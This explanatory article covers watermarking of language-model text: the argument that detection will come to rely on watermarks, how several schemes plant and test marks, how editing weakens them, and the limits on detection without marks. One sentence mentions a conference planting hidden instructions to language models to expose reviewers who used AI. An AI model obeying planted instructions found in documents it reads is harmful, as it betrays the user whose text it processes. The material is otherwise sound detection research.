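# Watermarking AI-Generated Text and the Claim That Detection Will Come to Depend on It

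## The claim that detection will come to depend on watermarks

Detecting AI-generated text means working out whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One way to detect its output is to look for unintended traces that models leave in their writing. Another is to use a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's provider adds to the model's word choices. The provider is the company that runs the model and controls how it generates text. Anyone who has the key, a secret number, can later test a text for the pattern. Watermarked text reads normally and contains no hidden characters.

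Since 2023 some researchers have argued that as models improve, their writing will become indistinguishable from human writing, so the search for unintended traces will fail and detection will depend on watermarks. Providers have begun to use them. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and that Anthropic announced in August 2026 that all text from its new Claude models would carry a watermark. A European Union law that took effect the same month requires providers to mark what their systems generate.

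### Who needs to know

Teachers want to know whether an essay reflects a student's own understanding, and consumers want to know whether a person wrote an advertisement. The statistician Ambuj Tewari gives these examples in *It’s starting to look like we’ll never come up with a good…* (2025) and adds that rules on AI writing are easy to draft but hard to enforce without reliable detection. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text*, by Tang, Chuang and Hu, describes an instructor at Texas A&M University who had no detection tool and so pasted students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked it whether it had written them.

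Someone who wants to know whether a model wrote a text usually has only the text. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) mentions a senior reviewer at a conference who is checking a peer review, and a curator who is filtering data for training later models. The curator is worried about model collapse, a loss of variety and performance that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on generated text. Two of the main machine learning conferences have already checked for generated text. ICML used hidden instructions to language models to expose reviewers who had a model write their reviews, and one track of NeurIPS screened its 2026 submissions for AI-generated content.

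A curator who mistakes some human pages for AI-generated text and throws them out loses little, but a teacher who wrongly accuses a student of using AI does real harm. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) note in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that such accusations have already made the news and fall more often on non-native English writers.

### How a language model writes

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. 200 tokens come to about 150 English words. Models split text differently. Wang and Li show that "watermark" is one token in Qwen2.5, two in GPT-Neo ("water" and "mark"), and three in TinyLlama ("wat", "erm" and "ark").

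Christ and colleagues define generation as a loop. The model takes the user's prompt and all the tokens generated so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a special token that means "done". In this definition, the model always gives the same probabilities for the same input, so only the draw is random. A watermark acts at the draw or just before it.

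Some draws involve more chance than others, and entropy measures how much. Suppose that after "The weather was" a model gives "cold" a probability of 1/2, "mild" 1/4, and "grim" and "glorious" 1/8 each. Drawing a token of probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* random bits, where one bit is one toss of a fair coin. So "cold" takes one bit and "grim" takes three. The entropy is the average over all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

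H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits

After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and one other token 0.01. The entropy is then about 0.08 bits, and it would be zero if only one token were possible. Christ and colleagues define the empirical entropy of a finished response as the sum, over its tokens, of the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. They point out that if a model has only one possible response to a prompt, nobody can watermark that response without detectably changing it.

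### Features of the text and planted marks

Detection without a watermark relies on differences that happen to exist between machine and human writing. Tang and colleagues collect several from early studies of ChatGPT. Its answers had a less varied vocabulary than human answers, used more nouns, determiners and conjunctions, and expressed less negative emotion. Machine text also tends to be more predictable, meaning that a language model assigns higher probabilities to its words than to words written by people. A detector can be a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds of writing, or a statistical test on those probabilities.

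A watermark test does not rely on any of this. The key determines which tokens the watermark favoured at each point in the text, and the tester counts how often they occur. A person who has never seen the key will use the favoured tokens about as often as chance predicts, whatever their style, while the watermarked model will use them more often. In Tewari's terms, the task moves from detection to verification, since the tester checks for a particular provider's mark rather than a resemblance to machine writing. As *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) explains, a positive result is evidence that a model with a watermark produced the text, but a negative result cannot show that a person did.

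Tang and colleagues call the two approaches black-box and white-box detection. Outsiders can do black-box detection using only samples of a model's output. White-box detection requires control over how the model generates text, so in practice the developer has to do it.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Detectors generally produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a text. In an invented example, a school tries a detector at three thresholds on 1,000 essays by people and 1,000 by a model.

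| Threshold | Human essays flagged | Machine essays flagged | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 400 | 1% | 40% |
| Middle | 100 | 800 | 10% | 80% |
| Lenient | 400 | 980 | 40% | 98% |

The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine texts that it correctly flags. For a watermark detector, the two groups are texts without the mark and texts with it. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of roughly 0.92.

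The detector could still be useless to the school, even though that result sounds good. The strict threshold misses 600 of the 1,000 machine essays. The middle one catches most of them, but if models wrote only 50 of every 1,000 essays that students hand in, it would flag 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 honest essays, so about seven in ten accusations would be false.

Tang and colleagues warn against averages for this reason. They imagine a detector A that identifies 1% of machine texts perfectly and guesses on everything else, and a detector B that is right 50.5% of the time on every text. Both have the same average accuracy, but only A gives solid evidence, and it does so for only a few texts. They advise fixing a low false positive rate and reporting the detection rate at that level. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures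 for its own watermark in this form, with a detection rate of about 80% for 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%.

### The claim and its premises

Tang and colleagues state the claim most directly, in an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. They had circulated a first version, *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT's release. They write that detection without a watermark works for now because models leave detectable signals in their text, but that it will become less viable as models advance and "ultimately become infeasible". Reliable detection, they argue, will then depend on watermarking. They present this as their opinion and base it on the rapid improvement in the quality of generated text.

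Christ and colleagues, who are cryptographers and theoretical computer scientists, take the same view. They call the usual heuristic tests increasingly fragile, and "hopeless" as model outputs approach human text. To illustrate this, they reveal that a model wrote the first paragraph of their introduction. Their main subject is a watermark that nobody can detect without the key.

Similar statements appear across the literature. *M4* (2023), a study of detection without watermarks, cites Tang and colleagues, among others, for the prospect that such detection may become "nearly impossible". *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) says that the statistical tendencies of machine text grow less obvious with each advance. *Beyond Detection* (2026) repeats the concern in the context of education. The number of these statements is limited evidence for the claim, because papers that propose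 watermarks use it as motivation and seldom test it.

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Detection without a watermark needs a difference between the texts that models produce and the texts that people produce.
2. Progress in language models removes that difference.
3. A planted mark does not depend on that difference.
4. Nothing else would work.

Therefore reliable detection will depend on watermarks.

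Detection needs a difference between human and model text, almost by definition. If a passage is exactly as likely to come from a person as from a model, nothing in it can show which of them wrote it. How large the difference has to be is still an open question. Researchers measure it with the total variation distance, a number from 0 (the two sources produce every text with the same probability) to 1 (they never produce the same text). *Beyond Detection* reports that at distances below 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUROC under 0.7, but that limit applies to a single sample. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) compares two theoretical results. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that the best possible detector gets drastically worse as models get better at emulating human text. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that detection remains possible with enough samples, as long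 as the two distributions are not exactly the same. If a small difference is enough once the tester has a long text, or several texts from the same source, the first premise is still true but no longer limits detection very much.

The second premise is a forecast, and it is easy to accept too quickly because "indistinguishable from human writing" has two meanings. It can mean that readers judge the text to be as good as competent human writing, or that the text has the same distribution as human writing. The second condition is far stricter, since the model would have to choose its words and constructions as often as people choose them. A model could write better than most people and still be easy to recognise. Companies also don't necessarily aim for imitation. Post-training, the later stage of training that gives a model its assistant manner, also gives it preferences in wording, and these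 may pull its prose away from the human pattern. Strong evidence against the premise would be detectors that use no watermark and keep a high detection rate, at a low false positive rate, across successive generations of models. It would also count against the premise if human readers kept spotting machine text. Tewari mentions studies in which people who use AI writing tools heavily identified it accurately.

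The claim that a watermark does not depend on differences between human and machine writing rests on the key. *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023) states that watermark detection does not rely on features of human or generated writing, and *SAMark* (2026) repeats the point. Christ and colleagues require their watermark to be sound, which means that any text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of testing positive, however much it resembles the model's prose. Under an idealised assumption about the function that turns the key into scores, Wang and Li prove that a tester using their scheme can set the threshold for any chosen false positive rate without collecting samples of human writing. A scheme whose false positives rose as human and machine writing converged would count against the claim.

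However, a watermark's independence from the differences between human and machine writing isn't enough to support the conclusion. The watermark must also be strong enough to detect, which requires enough entropy and length in the text, and it must survive any changes made before testing. Rijo's headline figure for OpenAI, a detection rate of 17% after changes to a quarter of the words, concerns survival after editing.

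The last premise rules out the alternatives to watermarking, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternatives is. Tang and colleagues sort detection into two kinds, black-box and white-box, so if black-box detection fails, only white-box detection remains. In a study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) distinguishes five methods: watermarking, detection without watermarks, structural marking, metadata, and logging. Structural marking alters the model's parameters so that its outputs carry a signal. Metadata is a signed record that accompanies a document. In logging, the provider keeps a copy of everything its model writes and searches the copies for a match. Puccetti finds that no single method, including watermarking, meets all the requirements of the EU law. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays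 in Writing Assessment* adds another method, a record of the writer's keystrokes, which differs between composing an essay and copying one out. Any of these alternatives would count against the premise if it worked at scale for the people who need to know whether a text is AI-generated.

### A strong conclusion and a weaker one

Some people draw the strong conclusion from this argument, that watermarks alone will work. Others draw a weaker one, that detection will need some help from providers, whether they plant a watermark, keep a log or sign their documents. Tang and colleagues come close to the strong conclusion. Knott and colleagues took the weaker position in a 2023 paper listed in the references of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the title, they call for "detection mechanisms" as a condition for releasing a model to the public, and Puccetti cites the paper as a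 recommendation of logging. Every expert whom Scientific American interviewed for *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*, also from 2023, said that watermarking alone would not be enough, though one of them, the computer scientist Florian Kerschbaum, called it "one of the few technical alternatives that we have available".

A log that reliably matched texts to a model would refute the claim that only watermarks work, but it would support the claim that detection needs providers, because only the provider can keep the log. Reliable keystroke records would count against both claims, since a school can collect them without asking any AI company, and so would a detector that kept working from the text alone.

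Detection also needs help from every provider that matters. Tang and colleagues concede that their preferred solution assumes the developer keeps control of the model, which is not true of open-weight models, since anyone can download, run and alter them. Where the assumption holds, the developer decides what anyone else can detect. Outsiders have no access to a proprietary model's parameters, as *M4* observes, and cannot watermark its text as it is generated. A teacher could then test an essay only if the company behind the model had chosen to watermark its text and made a test available.

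## How a watermark is put into text and found again

A provider puts a watermark in the random draw that picks each token. Ordinary software discards the random numbers it uses for the draw, so nobody can reconstruct it later. To watermark the text, the provider instead uses numbers that look random but that anyone with the key can recompute. They come from a pseudorandom function, a fixed procedure that takes the key and the last few tokens and returns a number for each candidate token. Without the key, nobody can predict these numbers or tell them from truly random ones.

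The tester repeats the calculation at each position in a suspect text, feeding the key and the preceding few tokens into the function and using the resulting numbers to rate the token that comes next. Schemes differ in how they use the numbers to choose a token, and so in how much they disturb the model's probabilities.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that splits the vocabulary into a new green list and red list at every step. The software hashes the preceding token, producing a scrambled number that is always the same for the same token. This number starts a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into the two lists. If the provider mixes a secret key into the hash, only people with the key can rebuild the lists.

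In the simplest version, the model may use only green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a writer who doesn't know the lists has a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding red at each token, and a 1 in 65,536 chance of avoiding it 16 times in a row. But a strict ban harms predictable text. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and the model cannot write "Obama" when it is on the red list.

So in the main version the software only tilts the odds. A model first gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of each green token. This multiplies the token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2, and the software then rescales everything to add up to 1. Here is the effect on the four words that might follow "The weather was", for one pair of lists and for the same lists swapped round:

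| Word | Model's probability | "mild" and "grim" green | "cold" and "glorious" green | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 50% | 15% | 74% | 44% |
| mild | 25% | 54% | 5% | 30% |
| grim | 12.5% | 27% | 3% | 15% |
| glorious | 12.5% | 4% | 18% | 11% |

The watermark shifts the probabilities a lot here because any of the four words would fit. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" has a probability of 0.99, and putting it on the red list lowers that only to 0.93.

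To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Luck alone would give about γT green tokens. The square root is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance fluctuations around that number, so z measures how many standard deviations the count lies above luck. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a marked passage of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. A person would be expected to hit 9 green tokens, and the passage has 28. That gives z = 19 / √6.75, or about 7.3 (the paper prints 7.4). They put the probability of so high a count by luck at 6 in 100 trillion. This figure comes from the bell curve, which is a poor guide so far out for a short text. The exact binomial probability is about 5 in 100 billion, which is nearly a thousand times larger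 and still negligible.

The calculation assumes that each token's chance of being green is independent of the others, which is false when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that mentions Barack Obama thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one chance assignment. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once corrects for this.

The last column of the table shows a different weakness: the green list changes what the model tends to write. Even averaged over the two opposite pairs of lists, "cold" drops from 50% to 44%, and the rarer words "mild" and "grim" gain. Lowering δ reduces this change but makes the mark harder to find.

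### Aaronson's scheme

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that he worked out a scheme without this weakness at OpenAI in the fall of 2022. He gave many talks about it but never published a paper on it. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the details of the scheme, now known as Gumbel-max.

At each step the pseudorandom function gives every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. The software raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token, and picks the token with the largest result. Since r is below 1, a high power shrinks it, and the shrinking is worst for unlikely tokens. With some invented values of r, the weather example looks like this:

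| Word | p | r | r^(1/p) | Score if chosen, ln(1/(1−r)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| mild | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.30 |
| grim | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.69 |
| glorious | 0.125 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 1.20 |

The software picks "mild". The model thought "cold" twice as likely, but "mild" had the better number.

It may look as if this must distort the probabilities too, but it does not. For a candidate with probability p, the chance that r^(1/p) falls below some value x is the chance that r falls below x^p, which is simply x^p. The other candidates have probabilities that add up to 1 − p, so the chance that all of them fall below x is x^(1−p). The density of our candidate's own result at x is the derivative of x^p, which is p·x^(p−1). Multiply this by the chance that everything else is lower:

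p·x^(p−1) · x^(1−p) = p

The x cancels, so summing over all x from 0 to 1 gives p. Over all possible keys, each token is therefore chosen with exactly the probability the model assigned it. A watermark with this property is called distortion-free.

To test a text, the tester recomputes r for each token and adds up the values of ln(1/(1−r)). A token written without the key has a random r, and its score averages exactly 1. An unmarked text of T tokens scores around T, give or take √T, and the tester can calculate the exact threshold for any false positive rate. Marked text scores higher because an unlikely token usually needs a high r to be chosen. A chosen token with probability p has an average r of 1/(1+p), which is 2/3 for "cold" and 8/9 for "grim". If p is 1/n, its expected score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This is 1.5 for "cold", 2.08 for "mild" and 2.72 for each of the two rare words,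 with an average of 1.95 over the whole draw. A hundred draws like this one would score around 195, and unmarked text of the same length would score 100, give or take 10.

The test does not use the model's probabilities. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked how anyone could test a ChatGPT answer whose first few sentences had been cut off, since the probability of each word depended on the question and the missing sentences. Aaronson replied that solving this was in some sense the main technical achievement of the scheme. The probabilities matter only when the software chooses the token. The number r depends on the key, the token and the few tokens before it. The tester has all of these except at the first few positions after the cut, where some of the earlier tokens are missing.

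A tester could instead run the model on the text and see how well it predicts each word, but Goedecke, who writes a software blog, explains that this is worse. Running all of a company's models on every submitted text would cost too much, and the test would wrongly flag people who happen to write like the model. Someone is much more likely to sound like Claude by accident than to reproduce a keyed pattern.

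### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published the watermark that it uses in Gemini, SynthID-Text, in the journal *Nature* in 2024. It is also distortion-free, but it picks the token by holding a tournament:

1. The software draws a large number of candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats, so that "cold" will make up about half of them.
2. The key and the preceding tokens give every word in the vocabulary a string of random binary digits, one for each round.
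3. The candidates meet in pairs. In the first round, a word whose first digit is 1 beats a word whose first digit is 0, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winners meet in new pairs, and the second digit decides. This continues until one candidate is left, and the software adds it to the text.

Ten rounds would require 1,024 candidates for every token, so in practice the software calculates how each round changes the probabilities. Let G be the total probability of the words whose digit is 1. A round multiplies the probability of each of those words by 2 − G and the probability of every other word by 1 − G.

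In the weather example, suppose "mild" and "grim" are assigned a 1 in the first round, so G is 0.375. "Mild" rises from 25% to 41%, and "cold" falls from 50% to 31%. If the digits are reversed, "cold" rises to 69% instead. The average of 31% and 69% is 50%, the original probability of "cold", and the other three words also average out to their original values. The green list moved the same words in the same directions, but averaging its two results did not restore the original probabilities.

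The tester recomputes the digits and counts the ones. In unmarked text, about half the digits are ones, and in marked text, more are. Sander and colleagues note that SynthID-Text also includes a classifier, trained on examples, that estimates the probability that a text carries the mark. They don't use it because its false positive rate is not controlled and its estimates depend on the kind of text it was trained on. Using the classifier would give up one of the main advantages a watermark has over an ordinary detector.

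### The same answer every time

Averaging over keys hides repetition that users could notice, because a provider does not change its key at every draw. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding text determine the next token, and therefore the whole answer, so anyone who asks the same question twice gets the same words back. This is a loss for people who want several drafts to choose from. The model can also get stuck in a loop, because when a sequence of three or four tokens recurs, the same numbers recur and push the model towards the same continuation. SynthID-Text avoids the problem by drawing its candidates with fresh randomness each time.

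*TextSeal*, a May 2026 paper from FAIR, a research group in Meta Superintelligence Labs, proposes using two keys. For each token, the software picks one of the keys at random, choosing the second one time in ten by default, and then applies Aaronson's rule. Two runs of the same prompt soon use different keys for some token, and the answers diverge from there. The tester cannot see which key the software used for each token, so the test computes a score under each key and adds the two, weighted by how often the software uses each key.

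This loses some evidence. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), published five months later by much the same team, measures how much is lost when a fair coin chooses between the two keys. Only one of a token's two scores then carries any signal, so averaging them halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. The test is therefore weaker by a factor of √2 and needs about twice as much text to reach the same confidence. The new version blends the two keys into one set of numbers and mixes in fresh noise, so every token carries the full signal of the blended key. A provider could publish one of the keys to let anyone run a weaker test, and keep the other private.

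TextSeal2 also works with speculative decoding, which companies often use to save time: a small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model accepts or replaces them. In the Meta team's experiments, the large model supplied about a third of the tokens, as replacements or additions. Earlier methods either left those tokens unmarked or marked them with a different key. TextSeal2 marks them with the same keys as the other tokens.

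### An entropy budget

OpenAI announced its own watermark on October 5, 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The scheme, textGrain, accepts some loss of variety in the model's answers and lets the provider choose how much. Xiang Li, first author on the technical report, gave an example in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*. Suppose that after "The weather today is" the model gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% probability each. Half of all keys raise "warm" to 70% and lower "cold" to 30%, and the other half do the reverse. Averaged over all keys, each word stays at 50%. Under any one key, the model still varies its answers, but less than it would without the watermark.

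Entropy measures how much freedom the model has in a choice. If the watermark turns a 50/50 choice into a 70/30 choice, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so the watermark has removed 12% of the model's freedom. Aaronson's scheme removes all of it. In textGrain, a setting called β, between 0 and 1, limits the share of entropy that the key may remove, on average over keys. At β = 0 there is no watermark.

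In return for that 12%, the provider gets a mark that takes dozens of choices to detect reliably. In a text made up entirely of such 50/50 choices, a tester could count how often the word favoured by the key was used. At a false positive rate of 1%, the tester would need about 34 choices to catch half of all marked texts and about 92 to catch 95% of them. If the key decided each word outright, seven choices would be enough, because seven matches in a row occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Other schemes face the same trade-off as textGrain. *TextSeal2*, by Sander and colleagues, states the general rule that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. When they tuned several schemes to the same variety of output, without speculative decoding, the detection rates for 200-token answers were all between 81% and 91%.

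The scheme behind the 70/30 split is more elaborate than the others. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news site, describes an example from the technical report. The text so far is "The morning was", and the model gives the next word a probability of 0.30 for "warm", 0.25 for "cold", 0.15 for "mild", and 0.10 each for "calm", "sunny" and "bright".

1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into random blocks. Here "warm" and "calm" form a block with a total probability of 0.40, "cold" and "sunny" one with 0.35, and "mild" and "bright" one with 0.25.
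2. The key also produces a table of random numbers, with a row for each block and several columns.
3. The software divides each block's probability among the columns, putting as much as it can where the numbers are high. The block's shares must still add up to its original total, every column must receive the same total, and the average loss of entropy must stay within β.
4. The key selects one column, and that column sets the chances for this draw. In the example the three blocks now have 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27.
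5. The software draws a block with fresh randomness, and then a word from it in the model's original proportions. It draws "cold".

Under this key, the chance of "warm" falls from 30% to 3%, and the chance of "cold" rises from 25% to 49%. The rules in step 3 guarantee that the columns average out to the original probabilities. The blocks are needed because solving the problem separately for each of more than 100,000 tokens would take too long. Even with blocks, the Meta team measured a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in its implementation of textGrain, and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a stripped-down version.

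For each token, the test looks up the number in the table for the token's block and the selected column. It then sums scores much as in Aaronson's scheme. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied detection in very long texts when an editor has replaced most of the marked tokens and the model gave one token a high probability at most steps. They prove that under some of these conditions no test can find textGrain's mark, but a good test can still find the mark of Aaronson's scheme.

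They trace the loss to the table rather than to the entropy budget. With a fixed number of columns, a key can multiply a word's probability by at most that number, whereas Aaronson's rule can raise it from 1 in 1,000 to 1. Such rare words provide much of the evidence when a text is otherwise predictable. In one setting, they build a randomised version of Aaronson's scheme that gives up the same entropy as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not. Adding columns as texts get longer also helps. The finding concerns the limit as texts grow longer, not texts of ordinary length, but OpenAI could improve on its design while keeping the entropy budget.

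### Marks that nobody can detect without the key

As defined so far, the distortion-free guarantee covers only a single draw. It may not cover a whole answer, because the same window of preceding tokens can occur twice in one response. The same numbers are then used twice, so two draws that should be independent are not. Software can restore the guarantee for the whole answer by switching the watermark off whenever a window repeats. Even then, the guarantee does not hold against someone who collects many answers produced under the same key.

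Christ and colleagues call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model from the original, even after sending both any number of chosen prompts and comparing the answers. Aaronson's original scheme fails this test as soon as someone repeats a prompt. Schemes that add fresh randomness take longer to detect, but in Li's example a user who could sample both models would soon see that one chooses "warm" 70% of the time and the other 50%.

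Their construction avoids using the same pseudorandom numbers twice. The model starts its answer with ordinary random draws and no watermark, while the software keeps a running total of the text's empirical entropy. When the total passes a set amount, the software combines the whole opening with the key and uses the result to generate the numbers for the draws that follow. If the set amount is 128 bits, any opening that reaches it had a probability of at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. In practice, two answers will never share such an opening, so the numbers are always new. No one without the key can tell them from real randomness. The tester does not know where the opening ended, and so tries every possible point.

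The guarantee requires leaving the start of an answer unmarked. At 1.75 bits per token, as in the weather example, that would be the first 74 tokens, or about 55 words. Changing a single word in this opening also makes the test fail on any later text whose mark depends on it. Christ and colleagues prove that their test detects a watermarked response if the response's empirical entropy exceeds a threshold that grows with the square root of its length.

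They also show that some requirement of this sort is unavoidable. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" half the time. A sound test almost never flags a fixed text written without the key, such as "Yes", so "Yes" must test negative under nearly every key. If the watermarked model gave only answers that test positive, it would almost never say "Yes", and anyone could notice the change. If it kept saying "Yes" half the time, half of its answers would carry no mark. The same argument applies to any answer with a substantial probability, so a response can carry an undetectable mark only if the model could easily have written something else.

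### Text that leaves little choice

Schemes with weaker guarantees run into the same limit more gradually. In Aaronson's scheme, each draw in the weather example scored 0.95 above chance on average, while the draw after "The capital of France is" averages only 0.05 above chance. To score four standard deviations above chance, a text would need about 18 tokens if every draw were like the first and about 6,900 if every draw were like the second. When a commenter joked that a watermark would turn "2+2=4" into "2+2=5", Aaronson answered that the token after "2+2=" has almost no entropy, and that watermarks act only where there is some. textGrain's budget is a share of the entropy at each token, so it falls to zero where there is no entropy.

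Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence about the quick brown fox and a standard line of code that adds up an array. A person and a model would complete these in the same way, so no one could tell from the completion which of them wrote it. Forcing a different completion would make the text worse. In their trial on 500 passages of 200 tokens each, the test detected the watermark in all 375 passages with the most entropy. The misses were mainly low-entropy passages, typically ones where the model had reproduced human writing from its training data nearly word for word.

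How much this matters for computer code is disputed. Aaronson expects most code to have plenty of entropy, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing, and can write c=a+b or c=b+a. A reader replied that models copy the conventions of the code they are working on, formatting tools then standardise the spacing, and most variable names are short, which leaves little besides the comments. Neither cited measurements. There is some evidence for mathematics. According to Rijo, OpenAI found detection rates "substantially lower" there than for psychology.

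A test can recover some of the detection power lost to predictable passages by giving more weight to tokens where the model had a choice. Predictable tokens add noise to the total score but little signal. Sander and colleagues set the weights by running a small language model over the suspect text to estimate the entropy at each position. Without the weights, a typical marked text got a score that an unmarked one would reach about once in 63,000 tries. With them, it was about once in 1.6 million, or once in 160 million when the original large model estimated the entropy. The weights cannot help if the whole text is predictable, and computing them requires a language model, though not necessarily the one that wrote the text.

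The same problem may affect ordinary prose from current assistants, depending partly on post-training. If this later stage of training makes a model favour certain words and phrases, its probabilities become concentrated on fewer tokens, and a watermark has less influence over which token is chosen. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how closely a model sticks to its most likely tokens, has the same effect. Sander and colleagues describe watermarking at a temperature of 0.6 as mild compared with watermarking at 1.0.

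There is little evidence on how post-training affects watermark detection. A comment under Aaronson's post quotes an article about Pangram, a company whose detector uses no watermark. According to the article, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest models to detect because their training only taught them to approximate human writing, and today's models are easier because training has given them stronger preferences. That fits the idea that post-training narrows word choice, but it concerns a different kind of detection. Published detection rates come from different models, schemes and thresholds, so to measure the effect, researchers would have to watermark the same model before and after post-training. Post-training clearly leaves some room for a watermark, because Sander and colleagues detected 63% of the watermarked answers from GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained reasoning model from OpenAI, at a false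 positive rate of 0.1%.

If post-training does narrow word choice, it makes a model's text easier to detect by style but harder to watermark, because predictable wording leaves less entropy for the watermark. Tang and colleagues predict that model text will become indistinguishable from human text. Style detectors would then fail, but watermarks would work better because the wording would be as varied as in human prose, at least until somebody edited the text.

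## What has been proved about detection with and without watermarks

Theorists have worked out how well any detector could do on text without a mark, however clever its design. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the idea with two lotteries over all possible essays. One gives each essay the probability that a person would write it, and the other the probability that a model would. The detector sees one essay and has to guess which lottery it came from. Schnell lets it know every probability in both lotteries, which no real detector does. Its best strategy is then to name whichever source was more likely to produce the essay. Here is an invented world with only three possible essays:

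| Essay | Probability from a person | Probability from a model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The detector labels A "person" and labels B and C "model". It catches 80% of the model's essays and wrongly flags 40% of people's. A better program would not help, because people sometimes write B and C. The last column adds up to 0.6, the overlap between the two sources. The total variation distance, or TV, is 1 minus the overlap, or 0.4. If half of all essays come from each source, the detector's error rate is half the overlap, or 30%.

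The detection rate here exceeds the false positive rate by 0.4, which is the TV. For any pair of sources, no detector can achieve a wider gap than the TV. A detector achieves that gap by flagging exactly the essays that the model is more likely than the other source to write.

### A ceiling on AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this rule into a limit on AUROC. Picture the graph behind that score, with the false positive rate running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. The rule keeps every detector's curve on or below a line that starts at a height of TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. The part of the square above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting it from the whole square gives

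AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the triangle has an area of 0.125 and the best possible AUROC is 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the area is 0.405 and the best possible AUROC is 0.595, not much better than guessing. Some pairs of sources with the same TV are harder to separate, and the best detector's AUROC can be as low as 1/2 + TV/2, which is 0.75 when TV is 0.5 and 0.55 when TV is 0.1.

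The rule allows less detection when false accusations must be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 51% of machine texts when TV is 0.5, and 11% when it is 0.1. Sadasivan and colleagues note that catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89, so the two sources could overlap by no more than 11%.

### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this limit applies to a single sample, and that testers often have more than one. They give the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot, from which anyone can collect hundreds of posts.

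Suppose that 55% of a model's posts contain a dash, that 45% of people's posts do, and that the posts are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.1, and one post gives almost no evidence. But the model will use a dash in about 220 of 400 posts and a person in about 180, and chance usually moves either number by only 10 or so, so a threshold a little above 200 separates them well. The gap between the two counts grows in proportion to the number of posts, while the chance fluctuations grow only with its square root. The tester therefore needs four times as many posts to be equally reliable when TV is half as large. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV².

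The last column of this table extends the dash example to other distances, with the model's share of posts above 50% and people's share equally far below it:

| TV for one post | Highest possible AUROC, one post | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives, one post | Posts needed to catch 95% at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 16 |
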